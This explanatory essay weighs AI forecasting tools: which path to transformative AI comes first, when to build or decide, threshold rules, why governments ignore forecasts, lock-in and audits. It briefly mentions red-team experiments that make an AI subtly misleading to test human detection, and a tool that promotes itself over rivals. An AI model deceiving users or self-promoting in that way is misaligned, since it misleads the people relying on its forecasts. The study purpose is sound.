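Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* compares three paths. In one, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough quickly leads to superintelligence. Governments would then face it with roughly the institutions they have today, so it is most useful to prepare for automating safety research and perhaps for an agreed slowdown. In another, a "turbocharged economy", AI transforms industry first. Politicians take AI much more seriously, but governments may struggle to keep up with companies.

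The third path is "epistemics first", where epistemics means how people work out what is true. On this path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can do most other work. Large, avoidable mistakes become easier to spot, so planners should prepare for ambitious agreements and rely less on today's ways of making decisions.

Forethought thinks people can partly choose the order, and that the silent path is dangerous enough to be worth trying to leave. It is more confident that the order matters than it is about which path is likely. Events in 2026 don't fit any of the three paths neatly. AI forecasters matched the Metaculus Pros in the same year that METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Accurate AI forecasts now exist, but "epistemics first" also requires people to use them.

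### Can forecasting improve separately?

One objection is that forecasting and dangerous abilities come from the same general models, so a company that trains a better model improves forecasting, hacking and AI research at once. A separate forecasting project can mainly improve the scaffold and add some training. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress. If models improved twice as fast as before, they would match that gain in four and a half months. At ten times the pace, they would match it in less than one month.

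Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) gives some reasons to think that AI for understanding the world, through forecasting or policy analysis, could progress separately from AI for building things, such as software or robots. Builders usually get clearer feedback and can use more precise mathematics. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy information from many subjects and correct for political bias. Research on those problems might therefore improve forecasting more than it improves engineering. Finnveden suspects this would make the world safer but isn't confident.

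The distinction doesn't hold in AI research, because better predictions there help developers build the next model. A group worried about a fast take-off could train its forecaster on treaties and epidemics instead, though some of the skill might still transfer to AI research.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests treating any speed-up in AI progress as a downside. For a negotiation tool, this downside is probably small, because the tool might attract investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from other AI work. If a tool would noticeably speed up AI research, its developers should compare the benefit of having it early with what people could have done in the lost time.

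Better forecasts also help people with bad intentions. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) calls forecasting tools "double-edged swords" and guesses that they would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them. It's hard to say who would gain more, because cheap forecasts let a government monitor thousands of possible threats, but an attacker already knows which one is real.

### Build now or wait?

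Much of what people build now will soon be obsolete. Finnveden warns of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to outperform methods based on human know-how. A scaffold of hand-written steps may be pointless once a model can work out the steps itself. Finnveden also advises against doing what AI companies will do anyway, such as making agents that can work longer without help.

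Sometimes it is clearly better to wait for more capable models. In August 2024, Finnveden proposed having AI write and resolve forecasting questions, but worried that the models weren't quite good enough and that the next generation might make it much easier. By 2026, the AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used could do both well.

Other work, such as building a three-year record of live forecasts, takes calendar time however good the models become. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends starting early to collect data that depends on people, such as recordings of researchers' internal discussions. As AI takes over more of the development work, collecting this data could become the slowest part.

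Finnveden also suggests training models on text in date order. A developer could save a copy of the model at each date and test how well that copy predicts what happened next. Training in date order might make the model worse at other things, so developers need to try it on small models first. They also have to decide before an expensive training run begins, because they can't change the order afterwards.

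Forecasts for decades ahead need a different kind of preparation, since nobody can score them in time. Finnveden would use questions that resolve within a year to test which kinds of argument lead people to accurate forecasts. People would need to understand the findings, such as "arguments from analogy work badly", to judge whether they also apply to longer periods. In some experiments, a hostile team would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If people believed its bad forecasts about next year, they should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them about 2050.

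Officials also need time to learn where an AI forecaster tends to go wrong, which they won't have if they first use one in the middle of a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that purchasing rules and worries about data privacy could keep governments from using the best AI when it matters most. At ten times the old pace, five years' worth of progress would happen during six months of paperwork. It therefore makes sense to start early on records, data and official approval, and to leave some of the software until later.

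### Decide now or later?

A government can also postpone a decision until forecasts improve. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on protecting hospitals and power stations from AI-run cyberattacks. There is a 30% chance of attacks that would do $5 billion of damage, and the protection would prevent all of it if it were ready in time. In six months, a better forecaster will put the chance at either 60% or 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

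| Choice | What happens next | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | The protection is ready in time | $1 billion |
| Never build | 30% chance of $5 billion of damage | $1.5 billion |
| Wait six months | 40% chance that the forecast is 60%: build for $1 billion | $0.7 billion in total |
| | 60% chance that the forecast is 10%: don't build, and expect $0.5 billion of damage | |

If waiting did no harm, the better forecast would save $0.3 billion compared with building now. But the protection would be ready six months later. Let d be the chance that the attacks, if they come, arrive during those extra six months. Then:

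average cost of waiting = $0.7 billion + d × $1.2 billion

The second term comes from the cases where the forecast is 60% and the government starts building too late (0.4 × 0.6 × $5 billion = $1.2 billion). Waiting is cheaper only if d is below 25%.

A take-off makes d larger. Suppose the protection takes a year to build, and the attacks are equally likely to come at any time in the three years after that. A six-month delay then gives d = 6/36, or about 17%. Waiting costs $0.9 billion on average, so the government should wait. If progress runs twice as fast after the first year, the three-year period shrinks to 18 months. This raises d to 6/18, or about 33%, and the average cost of waiting to $1.1 billion, so the government should build at once.

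It may also be able to do the slow part, the designs and permits, first. If spending $0.1 billion on these now removed the six-month delay, the average cost would be $0.8 billion, which is less than the average cost of building everything now or of waiting.

Building is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 20%, so waiting makes sense only if the better forecast might fall below that. Alexander's most cautious guess about how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters implies moving a 50% forecast by about 14 percentage points. A similar improvement here would move the forecast to either 44% or 16%. Waiting for that forecast would save only $0.1 billion even if the delay did no harm, so with d at 17% the government should build now.

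Even that improvement may not come within six months. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander too quickly assumes AI forecasting will keep improving at its recent pace.

Small improvements in forecasting are worth more when they apply to many large decisions. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a US policy memo, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who says that forecasting individual strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and points out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. One point will rarely change any one decision, but when the stakes are that high, changing one in a hundred could save enough to pay for a lot of forecasting.

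### Rules set in advance

Governments and companies can also decide now what they will do if a test result or a forecast passes some threshold. They can then have the argument before the alarm, when it doesn't use up warning time. In the cyberattack example, the right threshold was 20%, from a simple rule:

respond if the probability is above (cost of responding / damage prevented)

If a $1 billion response would prevent $100 billion of damage, a 1% chance of that damage is enough to justify responding, and most alarms at that level will be false.

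False alarms can be common even with a fairly good test. Suppose five in every hundred new AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. For every hundred models, it flags an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones, so about two alarms in three are false. If a rule delays every flagged model, companies will soon ask the government to weaken it.

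If a second, independent test of the same quality also had to flag a model, false alarms would fall to about one per hundred models. But the two tests together would catch only 81% of the dangerous models, and the second test would use up warning time.

A rule can avoid some of this by starting with the least disruptive responses. A 5% chance of serious harm might trigger extra testing, 20% might trigger tighter security, and 60% might trigger a pause. False alarms would then be most frequent at the lowest threshold, where they lead only to extra testing.

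Test results are harder to dispute than forecasts but may come too late to act on. METR's review of Anthropic's July models, for example, took until November. Acting on a forecast could allow an earlier response. However, a company has a reason to forecast low if a high forecast would stop its work, so somebody else should make the forecast. Responding would also change the outcome, so the forecast should estimate the chance of harm if nobody responds.

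Some promises are possible only before people know who will benefit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them had won the race, it would have no reason to sign.

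Better forecasting could remove the incentive even earlier, because a country that learns it has a 90% chance of winning has less reason to share. Finnveden notes that people may similarly support a new forecasting method while they expect it to agree with them, then oppose it once they know it won't. Rivals should therefore agree on the rule, and on who will make the forecasts, before they see any results.

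The parties to a treaty should also agree on when to review it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could make some treaties binding indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them.

### Have better forecasts changed decisions?

Governments have had access to good human forecasts for more than a decade and have mostly not used them. In 2010, US intelligence officials started a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than those in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, found that analysts cited such forecasts in only about two finished reports a year. No agency took long-term responsibility for the market, and its funding ended in 2020.

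The Good Judgment Project's forecasts were even more accurate but had no more success. The intelligence agencies circulated the project's training materials, though none of the people interviewed knew of any attempt to use this kind of forecast in a finished report.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make crowd-forecasting projects last, and sorted their answers by obstacle. Sixty per cent named bureaucratic politics. For example, analysts who have built careers on their expertise gain little by citing a crowd that may contradict them. Fifty-six per cent named decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or lack of transparency. The interviewees all knew about these projects, so they may not be typical.

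These results are discouraging for AI forecasters. Their most obvious advantages are that they are easy to use and can explain their reasoning, but hardly anyone thought the main problems were that forecasts are hard to use or lack explanations.

Britain has had similar trouble. Its government started a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). But only about 200 took part regularly each month, and these figures don't show whether ministers used the forecasts. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* reports that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* reports that Downing Street also set up a forecasting operation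 and then disbanded it.

*Why forecasting fails decision makers* is by a former Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The adviser worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and expects that officials would send back a briefing as too technical if it contained a raw percentage. Senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about. People building AI forecasting tools similarly told the adviser that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

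The adviser finds numbers most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. The Swift Centre runs forecasting workshops, so it would benefit if more people took this view.

Planners often prefer scenarios, which describe several possible futures in detail. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* quotes Wei Li, a strategist at the investment firm BlackRock, who calls single long-term forecasts "basically pointless" and uses scenarios instead. The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June. Its five scenarios range from slowing progress to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The office had developed an earlier set in 2023 but didn't publish it until April 2025. A delay that long would make scenarios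 useless in a take-off.

AI could produce scenarios much faster. *Design sketches* describes a system that would simulate a crisis hundreds of times, with AI playing each government or company and another AI deciding what their choices lead to. Officials could then see which early events most often led to disaster. But if the AI deciding the results had a mistaken view of politics, all the simulations would share it.

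AI companies have tried forecasting too. Alexander mentions on Astral Codex Ten that Google DeepMind used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models, and the Swift Centre has worked with leading AI companies. Neither source describes a decision that changed as a result.

Forecasts clearly change decisions in trading, where the person who gets the forecast can act on it and keep the profit. Hurricane forecasts also reach people whose job is to act on them. In most of government, a forecast has to pass through several people who may lose something by using it.

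### Will people listen to AI?

Alexander doubts that better forecasts will do much for public policy. Governments already adopt policies that almost no expert supports, and he doesn't see why one more expert would stop them. People also post false claims online that they could correct immediately by asking the AI on their phones. Alexander himself didn't accept the AI forecasts for the treaty he supports.

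He has some hope that people will gradually come to trust AI forecasts more. People who think a human's forecast of 11% sounds made up may accept it from a machine. It's also easier to trust a familiar product that everyone can consult than a superforecaster most people have never heard of. If AI makes some impressive predictions over the next few years, people may slowly get used to relying on it.

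Finnveden is more optimistic about adoption. Human forecasting methods help, but not enough for outsiders to outperform experienced professionals, so professionals have been able to ignore these methods. A sufficiently good AI forecaster would give its users a larger advantage, and their competitors would have to adopt one too. People are also already used to giving AI systems numerical scores.

Businesses have a stronger incentive than governments to use good forecasts. A company that ignores them loses money to its rivals, while an intelligence agency can ignore them for ten years, as the US agencies did. Publishing AI's scores may persuade people who didn't know how accurate forecasts were, but it won't give analysts a reason to cite forecasts that compete with their own. *Design sketches* therefore advises developers to find someone inside each organisation who would personally benefit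 from introducing the tool and will risk their reputation on it.

### Who will have the best forecasts?

The best forecasts may be private. A trader whose AI can beat the market loses money by publishing its predictions. AI companies can also forecast with models they haven't released. If progress were ten times faster than before, a company that kept its best model to itself for three months would be ahead of the public by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

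Forethought worries that richer organisations will pull further ahead. If more computing power keeps improving forecasts, whoever can afford the most could use their better forecasts to outmanoeuvre everyone else, then spend the gains on more computing power.

With current systems, extra runs and more spending per question improve forecasts only up to a point, so a city government can probably afford a forecast almost as good as a bank's if both use the same model and the same public information. The larger advantages come from training a better model and having private data, which are much harder to buy.

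A small advantage in forecasting can also matter a lot when people are competing directly. Two traders may have nearly the same Brier score, but the one who is slightly more accurate or slightly faster can keep taking the other's money. A government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines isn't competing in this way and could do well with the second-best forecaster.

### Trust in an early tool

People may settle on a mediocre forecasting tool because it came first, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. The company behind a popular tool can then have it recommend itself and criticise its rivals. A better tool that arrives later may therefore get few customers.

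Published scores make this less likely in forecasting than in fact-checking, but they take time to collect. Suppose a new forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 better than the old one's, and the gap between them typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next. An agency would need about 400 questions to be reasonably sure that the new forecaster is better. At 30 questions a month, that would take over a year. ForecastBench asks 500 at a time, so a public test could give an answer much sooner, at least for questions that resolve quickly.

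Waiting for a trustworthy tool doesn't solve the problem, because some tool will be first anyway. Forethought notes that the people most worried about lock-in might make things worse by leaving the early market to others.

### Public forecasts, audits and funding

Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how an AI tool works and measure how it behaves. A company that profits from forecasting better than its rivals may keep its methods secret, but others can still score its forecasts. Forethought suggests that public-interest groups that can't afford to build the best tools could test them instead.

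Finnveden suggests having several institutions with different political views check the same AI systems, so that most people would trust at least one of those institutions. Evaluators could check whether an AI tells different audiences contradictory things, or test whether people know more or less about a subject after talking to it. He also proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions or review how other agencies use it.

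Publishing forecasts gives everyone the same information, which makes it harder to profit from other people's ignorance. But a public forecast that a particular power station is likely to fail could help someone planning to attack it, so governments would have to keep some forecasts secret. Finnveden wants opposition parties, governments and AI companies to get powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so they can check each other.

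Public money could pay for forecasts that traders have no reason to make, such as the likely effects of a safety law. A government might put pressure on a forecaster it funds, so having several funders would help. The money also has to go to the right work. The Swift Centre's director complains that funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting platforms and on reports that few decision-makers read. The director couldn't get funding for workshops that had interested the Bank of England and the team that trains 50,000 British officials. A public AI forecaster would need a budget for people who work with officials to find out what they have to decide and turn those decisions into questions the AI can answer.
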